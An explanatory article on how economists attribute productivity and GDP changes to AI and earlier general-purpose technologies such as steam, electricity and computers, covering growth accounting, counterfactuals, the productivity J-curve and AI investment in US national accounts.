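# Methods for Attributing Macroeconomic Changes to AI and Other General-Purpose Technologies

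## What it means to attribute an economic change to a technology

Attributing an economic change to a technology means estimating how much of the change would not have happened without it. Economists have made such estimates for steam, electricity, computers and industrial robots, and are now making them for artificial intelligence. The estimates also matter to lawmakers, because several proposals would start a policy automatically once AI's effect on jobs or growth passed a stated level.

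The most debated current case is the rise in US productivity growth. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and by about 2.2% a year from mid-2022, according to *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), an essay by the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson for the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy institute. Syverson calculates that if the faster rate held for a decade, GDP per head would end up 7% higher than otherwise. Attribution here means estimating how much of the extra 0.7 percentage points a year is due to AI.

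The 0.7-point figure depends on the choice of dates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) measures productivity growth over business cycles, and puts it at 2.3% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, against 1.5% over the cycle from 2007 to 2019. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* counts from the start of 2023 instead and gets 2.7% a year up to the third quarter of 2025. So compared with the 2010s, there are somewhere between 0.7 and 1.2 points to explain. But the Bureau's average since 1947 is 2.2%, and compared with that, Syverson's pickup disappears. Someone who regards the 2010s as the unusual decade could say that productivity growth has merely returned to normal.

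The timing also counts somewhat against AI as the cause. The acceleration began in mid-2022, ChatGPT came out that November, and Syverson points out that AI investment was then still small relative to the economy. AI may well have contributed later. Economists disagree on the causes. Ernie Tedeschi, in Axios' *Productivity is booming* (2026), credits heavier use of existing factories, servers and hotel rooms, while Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted in Fortune (2026), sees a large contribution from AI.

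### The counterfactual

All these readings rest on an assumption about what would have happened to the same economy without AI. Economists call this the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this difficulty the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" and stated it in the form statisticians still use. The effect of a treatment on a person, a firm or a country is the difference between the outcome with the treatment and the outcome without it, and only one of those outcomes ever occurs. If a ten-year-old spends a year on a new arithmetic course, for example, nobody can observe how that child would have scored after the same year on the old one.

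One way to estimate what would have happened without a technology is to assume that the thing under study would have stayed as it was. People do this when they flick a switch and credit it with turning on the light. Holland cautions that the inference fails if the light was already going on and off by itself. Comparing US productivity growth after 2022 with growth in the 2010s and crediting AI with the difference has the same flaw, because productivity growth has fluctuated since 1947.

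The other way is to compare averages across many people or firms, some treated and some not. The effect on a single firm can't be observed, but the average effect over a group can be estimated if the untreated firms show what would have happened to the treated ones without treatment. An assumption like this, which allows a comparison in the data to be interpreted as a causal effect, is called an identifying assumption. Holland argues that such assumptions are usually untestable, though researchers can often probe them.

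*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026), for example, compares productivity changes across firms that differed, before November 2022, in their exposure to generative AI, measured as the share of payroll that went to occupations whose work it can do. The identifying assumption is that without generative AI, those changes would not have varied systematically with exposure among firms in the same industry. That assumption could fail if productivity was already growing faster at the more exposed firms, which researchers can check in data from earlier years. It could also fail if demand for digital services shifted after the pandemic, just as the new tools arrived. To address this concern, researchers can drop the most exposed industries. If the result survives, the assumption is more believable, though not proven.

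Holland also insisted that an effect is always relative to some stated alternative, but discussions of AI tend to leave that alternative unstated. "Without AI" might mean a world in which nobody built large language models, one in which models stayed as they were in 2022, or one in which the money now going into data centres went into housing or factories. Two economists who use the same data but different alternatives will report different effects, and both can be right.

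### Which outcome

Attribution also depends on which outcome the technology is supposed to have changed. Output is the value of what an economy produces, adjusted for inflation, and employment is the number of people working or hours worked. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when people work better and also when they get more equipment, which economists call capital deepening. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth left over after counting growth in labour and capital. The labour share is the percentage of output that goes to workers as compensation. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 52.7% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics series, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

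Labour productivity and TFP can diverge. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) found that US labour productivity had risen much more than TFP since 2022. Its model sorts the past into periods of fast and slow productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the model gave a 57% chance that the country was in a fast period based on labour productivity, and a 21% chance based on TFP. Syverson, by contrast, holds that the pattern in labour productivity also appears in TFP. The San Francisco Fed's series adjusts for how intensively firms use their capital and workers, which may explain some of the disagreement. Whether AI appears to have raised productivity may therefore depend on the measure used.

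Syverson notes that if productivity doubled, employment would not halve, because lower costs would lead to lower prices and people would buy more. A technology can therefore greatly increase output per hour while having little effect on employment or raising it.

### Why generality makes the problem hard

A general-purpose technology is one that firms use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that makes further inventions easier. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) takes these three traits from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg and adds that most technologies have each of them to some degree. Steam, electricity and computers had all three to a high degree. AI is plausibly the newest general-purpose technology.

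A general-purpose technology is important because it spreads widely, but that also leaves few industries without it to serve as a comparison group, like the patients in a drug trial who get no drug. According to Jovanovic and Rousseau, American manufacturing sectors all took up electricity at about the same time, so by the 1920s an economist would have found few unelectrified industries. Computers spread less evenly. By 1975, six of 62 sectors already held more than 5% of their capital in computing equipment and software, while others did not adopt in earnest until after 1985, so researchers can compare early adopters with late ones.

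AI adoption is highest in information, finance and professional services and lowest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants. Firms choose whether to adopt, and *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026), a review of the available US statistics, reports that AI use is concentrated among large firms and young ones, and that users tend to have higher productivity and pay higher wages. A simple comparison of users with non-users would attribute to AI advantages that the users had before adopting it.

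A technology can also affect the comparison group. If a technology displaces factory workers and they look for jobs in services, their arrival pushes down wages there. A researcher who treats services as an unaffected comparison group will see that factories did badly relative to services but miss the harm to services. *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (Truth on the Market, 2025) explains that the full effect on factory workers is the gap between the two groups plus the technology's effect on the comparison group. The comparison group can also benefit, as when cheaper software lowers costs for firms that never bought any AI.

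The effects of a general-purpose technology are also delayed, because firms have to retrain people and redesign their work before it pays off. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of the electrical era to 1894, when electricity supplied about 1% of power in the median manufacturing industry, but measured productivity began to rise only after 1915. Since national accounts mostly leave out investment in reorganisation, measured growth can be too low early on and too high later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Syverson and two co-authors found that for earlier technologies the understatement could last well beyond a decade. Syverson concludes that slow measured growth during wide adoption would not show that AI was having no effect. That is a fair inference, but it also means that hardly any productivity figure from the early years could count against a large effect of AI,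 which makes estimates of such an effect a poor basis for a law.

### Contribution, relative effect and total effect

People who ask how much AI has changed the economy may be asking any of three questions, and much confusion comes from answering one with a figure that answers another.

An accounting contribution is the number of percentage points of growth assigned to a type of capital or a sector. For example, if spending on servers rises, one can use the return on each dollar of servers to calculate how much of the year's growth corresponds to that spending. Barro (1998), in *Notes on Growth Accounting*, describes the exercise as a breakdown of growth and a preliminary step towards explaining it. The breakdown does not show whether the growth would have happened anyway. If firms had put the same money into warehouses, there would be no contribution from the servers, but some of the growth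 would still have occurred and been assigned to warehouses.

A relative effect is how much more one group changed than another because of the technology. Most of the best-identified evidence on AI is of this kind. In a randomised trial, researchers give an AI tool to some workers, chosen at random, and withhold it from others. *AI and jobs* (2025) explains that the difference in performance then counts as the causal effect on those workers. But the trial only compares two groups in one setting, so it doesn't measure what happens to wages, prices and competitors once everybody has the tool.

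The total effect of a technology is the difference between the whole economy as it is and as it would have been without the technology. The opening question about US productivity is about this effect, which comparisons between groups cannot measure on their own. Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025), in *Estimating the Missing Intercept*, illustrate this with government spending. Suppose Virginia gets more of an increase in federal spending than Wisconsin. Comparing the two states shows how much an extra dollar spent locally adds to local output, which is exactly one dollar in their simple model. But the spending also raises interest rates equally in both states, which lowers output in both. The national gain is therefore less than one dollar per dollar spent. The state data cannot show how much less, because the comparison cancels out the loss the states share. Economists call the cancelled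 part the missing intercept.

Nobody knows in advance whether AI's shared effect on exposed and unexposed firms is positive or negative. Cheaper services or a boom in data-centre construction could help both groups, while lost incomes among displaced workers could hurt everyone who sells to them. A study could correctly find that exposed occupations shrank by 5% relative to others even if total employment rose.

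Holland thought statistics should concentrate on measuring the effects of causes rather than on the older search for the causes of effects. The opening question is of the older kind, since it concerns what caused a pickup. Trials and group comparisons measure the effects of AI. Using their results to explain the pickup requires a model of the whole economy, which has its own assumptions.

### Four methods

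Growth accounting splits the growth of output or productivity into contributions from labour and each type of capital, plus a remainder called total factor productivity (TFP). It weights each input's growth by that input's share of income. According to Barro, the key assumption is that an input's price equals what one more unit of it adds to output for society as a whole.

Exposure indices score occupations by how much of their work AI could do or speed up, or by how much people already use it for that work. Economists scale these scores up into a forecast for the whole economy or use them to group workers and firms for comparison.

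Difference-in-differences estimates a technology's effect by subtracting the change over time in a less affected group from the change in a more affected one. It depends on parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the technology.

Synthetic control compares a treated country or firm with a weighted average of untreated ones (the donor pool), with weights chosen so that the average tracks the treated unit's outcomes before treatment. The donors must be unaffected by the technology, and such donors become scarce as a general-purpose technology spreads.

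### Tests for an estimate that has to carry a policy

A legislature might want to extend unemployment benefits automatically once AI has cut employment by a stated amount, or two governments might want to write such an amount into a treaty. Four tests show whether an estimate is good enough for these uses, and they apply to every method.

The type of estimate needed depends on the purpose of the law. A rule about national job losses requires an estimate of the total effect, but a relative effect may be enough for a rule that helps one hard-hit occupation, since the aim is to identify who has fallen behind.

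An attribution estimate must rest on an identifying assumption that a hostile reader can inspect. Governments will contest an estimate that costs them money, and they will challenge this assumption because the data cannot settle whether it holds.

Speed and stability are the next considerations, and they conflict. The Census Bureau's survey of business trends comes out every two weeks and covers a period less than a month old, but it provides little evidence about causes. Its larger Annual Business Survey takes much longer. According to Goldschlag, answers about AI use in 2020–2022 came out in the autumn of 2024, and they almost entirely predate ChatGPT. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* with results for 2025 appeared in November 2026.

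Figures published quickly are later revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 0.8%, then cut it to 0.3%, as Quartz (2026) reported. It raised its third-quarter estimate from 3.6% to 4.9%, so a policy set to start at 4% would have started only after the revision. Growth over the full year to that quarter changed much less, from 2.1% in the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4%, so a longer window gives steadier figures but takes longer to show a change. Experts also revise their opinions as the data change. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, first wrote that gains from AI were not yet visible in the aggregate statistics, then wrote in March 2026, after a large upward revision, that signs of them were visible.

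A new definition can change a statistic more than any revision to the data. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI "in the production of goods and services" and began asking whether they used it "in any business function". The share that said yes rose from 10% to 17%.

The last test, whether an interested party could influence the number, is not only about dishonesty. BMO, a Canadian bank, compared forecasts of how much generative AI will add to annual US labour productivity growth. Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, forecast 1.8 percentage points in November 2025 and lowered that to between 1.0 and 1.2 in early 2026, while most private-sector economists forecast 0.1 to 0.3. BMO notes that Anthropic has a vested interest. The downward revision does not look like salesmanship, but a threshold that relied on a developer's own estimate would still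 be under the developer's control.

Smaller choices are open to the same pressure. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of AI in US banks that uses a form of synthetic control, counts a bank as an adopter once it first mentions AI in its filings with the securities regulator, from 2023 on. This definition is harmless in research, but if a tax or subsidy depended on the result, a bank could change its status by editing a paragraph in a filing.

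## Computers and US productivity in the 1990s: growth accounting

Output per hour in US business grew about one percentage point a year faster in the second half of the 1990s than in the first half. Over the same years, real business investment in computers more than quadrupled. Economists asked how much of the speedup came from computers, much as they now ask about AI, and most used growth accounting to answer. Their answers can now be checked against 25 years of later data.

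### From a production function to the equation

Robert Solow set out the method in 1957. It starts from a production function, a formula for how much an economy can make from its inputs:

Y = A × F(K, L)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and A is the efficiency with which the economy turns capital and labour into output. Suppose that K rises a little while L and A stay the same. The extra output is the marginal product of capital (what one more unit of capital adds) times the number of extra units. Dividing by Y shows that output grows by the growth rate of capital times a weight, and that the weight is the marginal product times K/Y. Labour works the same way, and a 1% rise in A raises output by 1%. Adding the three together gives:

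growth of Y = (marginal product of K × K/Y) × growth of K + (marginal product of L × L/Y) × growth of L + growth of A

Nobody can observe the marginal product of a whole economy's capital, so Solow used prices instead. In a competitive market, a firm keeps renting machines until the last one adds only as much as it costs to rent. The marginal product of capital then equals its rental price, and the weight on capital becomes total rent divided by total income. That is capital's share of income, which statisticians can estimate from the national accounts. The weight on labour becomes labour's share. If doubling both inputs doubles output, the two shares add up to one, and the equation is:

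growth of Y = capital's share × growth of K + labour's share × growth of L + TFP growth

TFP growth is the remainder. Solow used "technical change" as shorthand for any shift in the production function. Moses Abramovitz, another economist of the period, called the remainder "a measure of our ignorance", according to *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?*

To measure how much computers contribute to growth, economists split capital into types, each with its own share of income and growth rate. For example, an economy's output might grow by 4% a year and its hours of work by 1%. Labour earns 70% of income, computers earn 2% and other capital earns 28%. The stock of computers grows by 30% a year and other capital by 2.5%. Labour then contributes 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points, computers 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points, and other capital 0.28 × 2.5 = 0.7 points. These add up to 2 points, so TFP growth is the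 remaining 2 points.

Labour productivity in this economy grows by 3%, the 4% growth of output minus the 1% growth of hours. Economists split that figure using the growth of capital per hour. Computers per hour grow by 29% and contribute 0.58 points. Other capital per hour grows by 1.5% and contributes 0.42 points, and TFP again contributes 2 points. Computers earn 2% of income, yet they account for about a fifth of productivity growth because their number is rising so fast. Real accounts also include a term for labour quality, which rises when the workforce becomes more educated or experienced.

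### Solow's paradox and the speed-up after 1995

In a July 1987 book review, Solow wrote that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth had been slow since the early 1970s, although firms had spent billions of dollars on computers.

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, argued in 1994 that there was no puzzle, because computers were still too small a part of the capital stock to add much to growth. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), they calculate that the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17% a year in the first half of the 1990s but earned only 1.4% of income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to growth of about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

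Firms own most of their computers, so economists have to estimate the rent. Oliner and Sichel did this by adding a net return common to all types of capital, the machine's depreciation, and the fall in computer prices over the year. For personal computers in 1997, these were about 4%, 30% and 34%. The accounts therefore assume that $1,000 worth of personal computers added about $680 to output that year. Because the rent is so high, a small stock of computers can have a large weight. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) estimated in *Raising the Speed Limit* that IT (computers, software and communications equipment) made up 3.4% of the tangible capital stock in 1998 but 11.2% of the services that capital provided.

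Oliner and Sichel found that labour productivity growth rose from 1.61% a year in 1991–95 to 2.66% in 1996–99. Capital deepening at firms that used IT contributed 0.46 percentage points of the increase, and TFP growth at firms that made computers and the chips inside them contributed 0.26 points. Together they account for about two-thirds of the increase.

Oliner and Sichel inferred the efficiency of computer makers from prices. If the price of a chip falls steeply while input costs hold steady, its makers must be producing it more efficiently, or they would go out of business. Weak demand could also push prices down, so they checked the profit margin of Intel, the largest chip maker. It rose from 20% in 1990–95 to 25% in 1996–99, which supports the efficiency explanation, though the evidence comes from only one firm.

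Jorgenson and Stiroh measured a broader economy that included the services of housing and household appliances, and they compared 1990–95 with 1995–98. Labour productivity growth sped up by one percentage point, of which they attributed 0.49 points to capital deepening of all kinds and 0.63 to TFP, while slower growth in labour quality subtracted 0.12. They traced much of the TFP gain to the industries that made IT. Finance, insurance and real estate used IT heavily, but their productivity grew slowly. Jorgenson and Stiroh found little evidence of spillovers, meaning gains to users beyond what they had paid for.

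Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in 1999 that improvements in the production of computer hardware explained the whole rise in trend productivity growth, and that much of the remaining speed-up came from the business cycle. After the government revised its data later that year, Gordon's estimate of the rise in the trend went from 0.3 percentage points to 0.5, of which computer production explained 0.3. Oliner and Sichel did not try to separate the trend from the cycle, since that is hard to do during a boom.

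Two more years of data and further revisions changed the estimates again. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) reproduces an update by Oliner and Sichel that runs to 2001. The table compares it with their first estimate, regrouped here so that "making IT" covers all chips, not only those used in computers.

| Percentage points of the speed-up from 1991–95 | First estimate, 1996–99 | Revised estimate, 1996–2001 |
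|---|---|---|
| More IT capital per hour | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| More of other capital per hour | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| TFP growth in making IT | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Other TFP growth and labour quality | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| Total speed-up | 1.05 | 0.89 |

The IT rows add up to about four-fifths of the speed-up in the first estimate and slightly more than all of it in the revised one. The IT figures changed little between the two, and IT's share rose mainly because the estimated contribution of the rest of the economy turned negative, which reduced the total.

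The revised accounts also weaken Solow's paradox. In them, IT contributed 0.68 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in 1974–90, half of the 1.36% total. IT was therefore already adding to measured productivity growth when Solow made his remark, but growth from other sources was weak.

### After the boom

In 2000, the practical question was whether the US economy could grow faster permanently. Oliner and Sichel suspected that a sizeable part of IT's boost to growth would last for several years. Jorgenson and Stiroh were more cautious because the answer depended on computer prices, which had fallen by 28% a year in 1995–98, compared with 15% a year in 1990–95.

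According to Syverson's essay for the Economic Innovation Group, labour productivity grew by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, then slowed to 1.5% a year in the 2010s. Some years after the boom, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh found that IT had become less important after the dot-com crash of 2000. They still expected private-sector productivity to grow by about 2.4% a year over the next decade, which was far too high.

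Growth accounting measured computers' contribution to growth in the 1990s reasonably well, but it included no theory of how fast computer prices would fall afterward. That contribution is computers' share of income multiplied by the growth rate of the computer stock, so for a given share it shrinks when the stock grows more slowly, even if computers do as much work as before. Computers may well have been more useful to the economy in 2015 than in 1998 while adding less to annual growth.

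### Steam and electricity

Crafts applied the same equation to Britain between 1760 and 1910, counting stationary steam engines and railways. James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, yet steam added only 0.01 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth before 1800 and 0.02 from 1800 to 1830. The contribution reached 0.20 in 1830–50, peaked at 0.38 in 1850–70 and then fell to 0.21.

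The early figures are small because steam was a small part of the economy. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year between 1800 and 1830, but steam engines earned only 0.4% of income, and the product of the two is less than 0.02 percentage points a year. By 1830 steam had only just caught up with water as a source of power. The early engines burned a lot of coal, so water remained cheaper for many uses until high-pressure engines became practical in the middle of the century.

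Crafts estimated the gain from more efficient steam power as a social saving, the difference between what a given amount of work costs with the old version of a technology and with the new one. A horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, in 1900 prices. Multiplying the saving by the 9.7 million horsepower in use in 1910 gives about £38 million, or 1.84% of GDP, which is equivalent to 0.05 percentage points of growth a year over the 40 years.

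Steam never contributed as much to growth as IT did even in 1974–90. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001) concludes that the real puzzle is why economists expected so much from computers so soon. Some economists think AI will have an effect sooner than steam did, because software production is already about 4% of GDP in some countries, a share that steam-engine production reached only in the 1860s (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues 2025, *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*).

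The economic historian Paul David compared the electric motor with the computer in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), published when the productivity paradox was at its height. He reported that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899 and about half of it some two decades later, and that the gains in productivity came in the 1920s.

Factory layout caused part of the delay. The History News Network, retelling David's argument, describes how a steam-powered factory stacked its floors around one large engine, with belts that all ran at the same speed. A firm that only replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) shows that firms gained more when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them get more output from the same capital and labour.

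The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* adds that new limits on immigration had made American workers more expensive by the 1920s, which gave factories another reason to use less labour. Immigration policy may therefore explain some of that decade's productivity surge, but growth accounts do not measure its effect separately.

### The productivity J-curve

National accounts mostly leave out investments such as redesigning a factory, and this omission produces the productivity J-curve. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson worked out how the omission distorts measured productivity.

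A hypothetical firm's staff work 100 hours and make 100 units of goods. One year, they spend 5 of those hours redesigning the firm's work around computers and make 95 units. Measured productivity falls by 5%, although the redesign is itself worth 5 units. The next year, they stop redesigning and make 110 units in 100 hours. Measured productivity rises by about 16%, from 95 to 110, while the true gain is 10%, from 100 to 110.

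Growth accounting then also overstates TFP. The new organisation is a form of capital that helps produce the 110 units, but statisticians do not count it as an input, so growth accounting attributes its contribution to TFP.

Measured growth is too low while firms are raising the share of their effort that goes into this uncounted investment, and too high once the share falls back. Syverson reports that for other technologies the cumulative error could reach more than 10% of measured productivity. Over a decade, that is about one percentage point a year, as large as the speed-up of the late 1990s. With an error that large, growth before 1995 could have been faster than measured, or part of the boom could have come from earlier reorganisation. Researchers do not observe the uncounted investment directly, and the size of the correction depends heavily on how they estimate it.

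### What the accounts assume

Oliner and Sichel assume that every type of capital earns what it adds to output. They give all assets the same net return, arguing that a firm would otherwise move its money to the better asset. But firms make mistakes, and some of their IT spending in the late 1990s earned much less than they had hoped.

If computers in the round-number example above really added half of what the accounts assume, their contribution would fall from 0.58 points to 0.29, and TFP would rise by 0.29 points. The total would still be 3%, because TFP is calculated as the remainder. The accounts therefore cannot be used to detect an error in an income share.

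The growth accounting equation would hold even if there were no production function for the whole economy. National income equals wages plus capital income by definition, and taking growth rates of both sides gives the same equation, with growth in wage rates and returns to capital in place of TFP growth. Interpreting that term as technological change requires the assumptions about competition.

The estimates also depend on how statisticians adjust prices for quality. If a computer costs the same as last year's but is twice as powerful, its price has in effect halved. US statisticians made this kind of adjustment for computers but for only about 38% of software investment. For much of the rest, they measured prices by the cost of programmers' time, which assumes that programmers never become more productive. Jorgenson and Stiroh recalculated their estimates assuming that software and communications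 equipment prices fell faster. In their most extreme case, labour productivity growth in 1995–98 rises from 2.37% to 2.72%, and the contribution of software capital more than doubles, from 0.19 to 0.45 percentage points. But growth in the early 1990s also rises, so the speed-up increases only from 1.00 to 1.07 points. Errors that persist across periods mostly cancel when the periods are compared, so the estimated speed-up is more reliable than the estimates for either period.

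Growth accounting results also depend on what counts as investment. Until October 1999, the US national accounts did not treat software as investment. The change let Oliner and Sichel include programs that firms wrote for themselves or ordered from consultants, and their estimate of software's contribution to growth rose. The accounts still did not count training and reorganisation, which are central to the J-curve, as investment.

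These choices explain why estimates for the same machines differed so much. Oliner and Sichel compared studies of what computer hardware added to growth in the late 1990s:

- Karl Whelan found 0.82 points a year, because Whelan assumed that old computers stay fully productive until firms scrap them.
- Their own method gave 0.58.
- Jorgenson and Stiroh had 0.36, partly because they spread the contribution over a broader economy. They later changed their method and got 0.46.
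- Michael Kiley found *minus* 0.27 for 1985–98, because Kiley subtracted the output that firms lose while they install new systems.

Oliner and Sichel object that Kiley's model treats the costs of training and support as temporary, although computer systems always need support. This is a reasonable objection to the size of Kiley's figure, but the disruption is real, and no national accounts measure it. In the J-curve model, the same lost output is an investment that raises output later.

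### Why a contribution is not a counterfactual

Even with perfect data, growth accounting would not show how much other capital firms would have accumulated without computers. Crafts thinks finding out would take a complex model.

Jorgenson and Stiroh found that non-IT investment fell as a share of output in the late 1990s, as firms responded to cheap computers by buying more of them and relatively less of other things.

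Growth accounting assumes that every asset earns the same net return. Of the 68 cents that a dollar of personal computers earned in 1997, 64 covered the machines' loss of value and 4 were the net return. Under this assumption, the last dollar a firm spent on computers was worth no more to it than the last dollar it spent on a warehouse, so investing in something else might not have been much worse at the margin. TFP growth among computer makers is a better guide to what the technology added, since it means more output from the same inputs. But it doesn't account for what the engineers who designed chips would have improved in a world without computers.

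Growth accounting can also understate the contribution of computers. Cheap computing made some other investments worthwhile, such as the warehouses and delivery networks of online shops. The warehouse is counted as "other capital", although nobody would have built it without the computer. Crafts calls this effect crowding in and the opposite effect crowding out. Growth accounting cannot show which was larger.

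A legal trigger tied to such a contribution would respond to investment as well as to any effect of the technology. If Congress had written a rule in the 1970s that took effect when IT contributed half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, the rule would have been in force when Solow wrote that computers were missing from the productivity statistics. In the revised accounts, IT's average contribution over 1974–90 was above that level.

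## AI in the US growth figures since 2023

AI first showed up in US economic statistics as spending. Large technology companies spent more than $275 billion on buildings and equipment in the first three quarters of 2025, compared with $245 billion in all of 2024. Much of the money went into data centres, where AI models run. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), of the Bank of Italy, traced this spending through the national accounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. They left out productivity because they thought it was too early to measure AI's effect on it.

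### How AI spending enters GDP

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Statisticians subtract imports because another country produced them. If a company buys a $100,000 server assembled in Mexico, US investment and imports both rise by $100,000, and GDP does not change. If the company pays an American builder $100,000 to construct the building that houses the server, GDP rises by $100,000.

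Most of the cost of a data centre is hardware, much of it imported. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Asia make them, and much of the server assembly takes place in Asia and Mexico. The table shows Carpinelli and colleagues' findings for 2025, with all growth rates annualised.

| | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of investment in IT equipment and software | 36% | 20% | 5% |
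| Growth of computer imports | 236% | 47% | 24% |
| Contribution of that investment to GDP growth, after subtracting tech imports (points) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Contribution of consumer spending (points) | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| GDP growth | −0.6% | 3.8% | 4.3% |

IT investment is about 4% of GDP, so its 36% growth adds about 1.4 percentage points to GDP growth before imports are subtracted and 0.3 after. A policy set by law to start once AI investment added a full percentage point to growth would have started in early 2025 using the first figure, but not in any of the three quarters using the second.

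Many commentators in 2025 used the larger kind of figure. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that IT equipment and software accounted for 92% of the increase in US demand in the first half of the year. The investment bank Evercore ISI estimated that the AI boom accounted for 70% of growth in that half before subtracting imports, and a much smaller share, close to the Italian estimate, after subtracting them. Carpinelli and colleagues say the net contribution averaged around 20% of GDP growth over the nine months, although the rounded figures in the table give about 15%.

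Subtracting imports introduces its own errors. The price of an imported server includes payment for a chip designed in California, and if the accounts do not fully record that payment as an American export, they understate US output. A firm may also import a server in one quarter and install it in the next, because servers can sit in a warehouse for months between the port and the data centre. In the first quarter of 2025, computer imports grew 236% and computer investment grew 104%, which suggests that the 0.3 is too low for that quarter and that some later figures are too high.

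The result also depends on which categories count as AI. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), from the St. Louis Fed, covers hardware, software, research and development, and data centres, and compares the current boom with that of the late 1990s. This broad list misses less AI spending but includes more spending that firms would have made anyway, such as purchases of ordinary payroll software.

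All these figures measure demand, so they would be the same even if every new data centre stood idle after it opened. Like the growth accounts for computers, they do not show how much lower GDP would have been without the boom. Investment in housing and other buildings fell during those quarters, and nobody has shown how much of the fall was due to competition from data centres.

There are signs that the boom has strained supply. The Kansas City Fed's *Has the Investment Boom Expanded U.S. Productive Capacity?* found that US manufacturing capacity had grown almost entirely in computers, communications equipment and semiconductors, which make up about 3% of manufacturing output. Elsewhere the boom led to higher prices and more imports. According to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026), some Federal Reserve officials saw clearer evidence that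 AI investment was raising demand than that it was raising productivity, so they worried about inflation.

### From servers to services

Once a data centre opens, it adds to GDP by selling computing. Carpinelli and colleagues give the example of a rack of 72 AI chips, which costs about $4.5 million to install. Cloud companies quote rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for such a rack, and running it costs about $0.2 million. At those rents, a fully rented rack pays for itself within a year, and the annual sales of new data centres could soon be about as large as the investment in them. These are list prices, though, and large customers negotiate discounts.

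GDP counts the sale of an AI service directly only if the buyer is a final user. A household's ChatGPT subscription adds to consumption. If a carmaker buys the same service, it is an input, like steel, and GDP rises only if the carmaker then produces more or spends less on other inputs. Nobody has data on how sales divide between the two kinds of buyer. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that most still go to final users, because few firms outside the industry use AI heavily.

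They also measured the output of the industries that make computers, process data and design computer systems. Those industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, more than net investment did, because their output includes services produced with equipment bought in earlier years. But that output also includes much that is unrelated to AI.

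Data centres also raise labour productivity through these services, since they sell a great deal per hour of work. In growth accounting, an imported server is capital like any other and adds to productivity growth through capital deepening. The same server can therefore add nothing to GDP in the quarter when a firm buys it and a good deal to output per hour over the next few years.

### Letting software stand for AI

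National accounts have no category for AI, so Bontadini and colleagues use software as a proxy. They produce the largest estimate of how much AI has already affected US productivity. They argue that machine learning is a new way of writing software, in which the computer learns from data the rules that programmers once wrote by hand, and that firms mostly receive AI as software. They also count software research and development, which was about 45% of all US business R&D in 2022, because it includes the cost of training AI models.

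The accounts divide software's contribution into a production effect and a use effect. The production effect is TFP growth in the industries that make software, multiplied by those industries' share of the economy. From 2017 to 2024, TFP in software grew by 5.6% a year and the share was about 6.3%, so the production effect was 0.37 percentage points a year (calculated from unrounded figures). The use effect is the growth of software capital per hour worked across all firms, multiplied by the share of income that software earns. Software capital per hour grew by nearly 10% a year and software earned 6.9% of income, so the use effect was 0.67 points a year.

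Together the two effects add 1.0 percentage point a year, half of the 2.0% growth in labour productivity. From 2012 to 2017 they added 0.4 points. Software's contribution rose by 0.6 points while productivity growth rose by 1.2, so Bontadini and colleagues also attribute half of the acceleration to software.

They include software that software firms use themselves, which provides about a third of the use effect. This matters for their view of AI as an "innovation in the method of innovation", a technology that speeds up the making of new technology, because a better programming tool makes programmers more productive in writing the next one.

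The weak point is treating software's contribution as AI's. Productivity grew by only 0.8% a year in 2012–17, so software's 0.4 points were half of the total then too. Using software as a proxy for AI would therefore imply, implausibly, that AI already accounted for half of US productivity growth before the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. A more cautious reading would attribute at most the 0.6-point increase to AI, and part of that probably came from cloud computing and from business moving online during the pandemic.

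Software's contribution to growth was also rising long before 2012. Oliner and Sichel's accounts, which Bontadini and colleagues cite for comparison, show software capital adding 0.09 percentage points a year in 1974–90 and 0.27 in 1996–99. Some further rise was likely even without advances in AI, but there is no estimate of its size.

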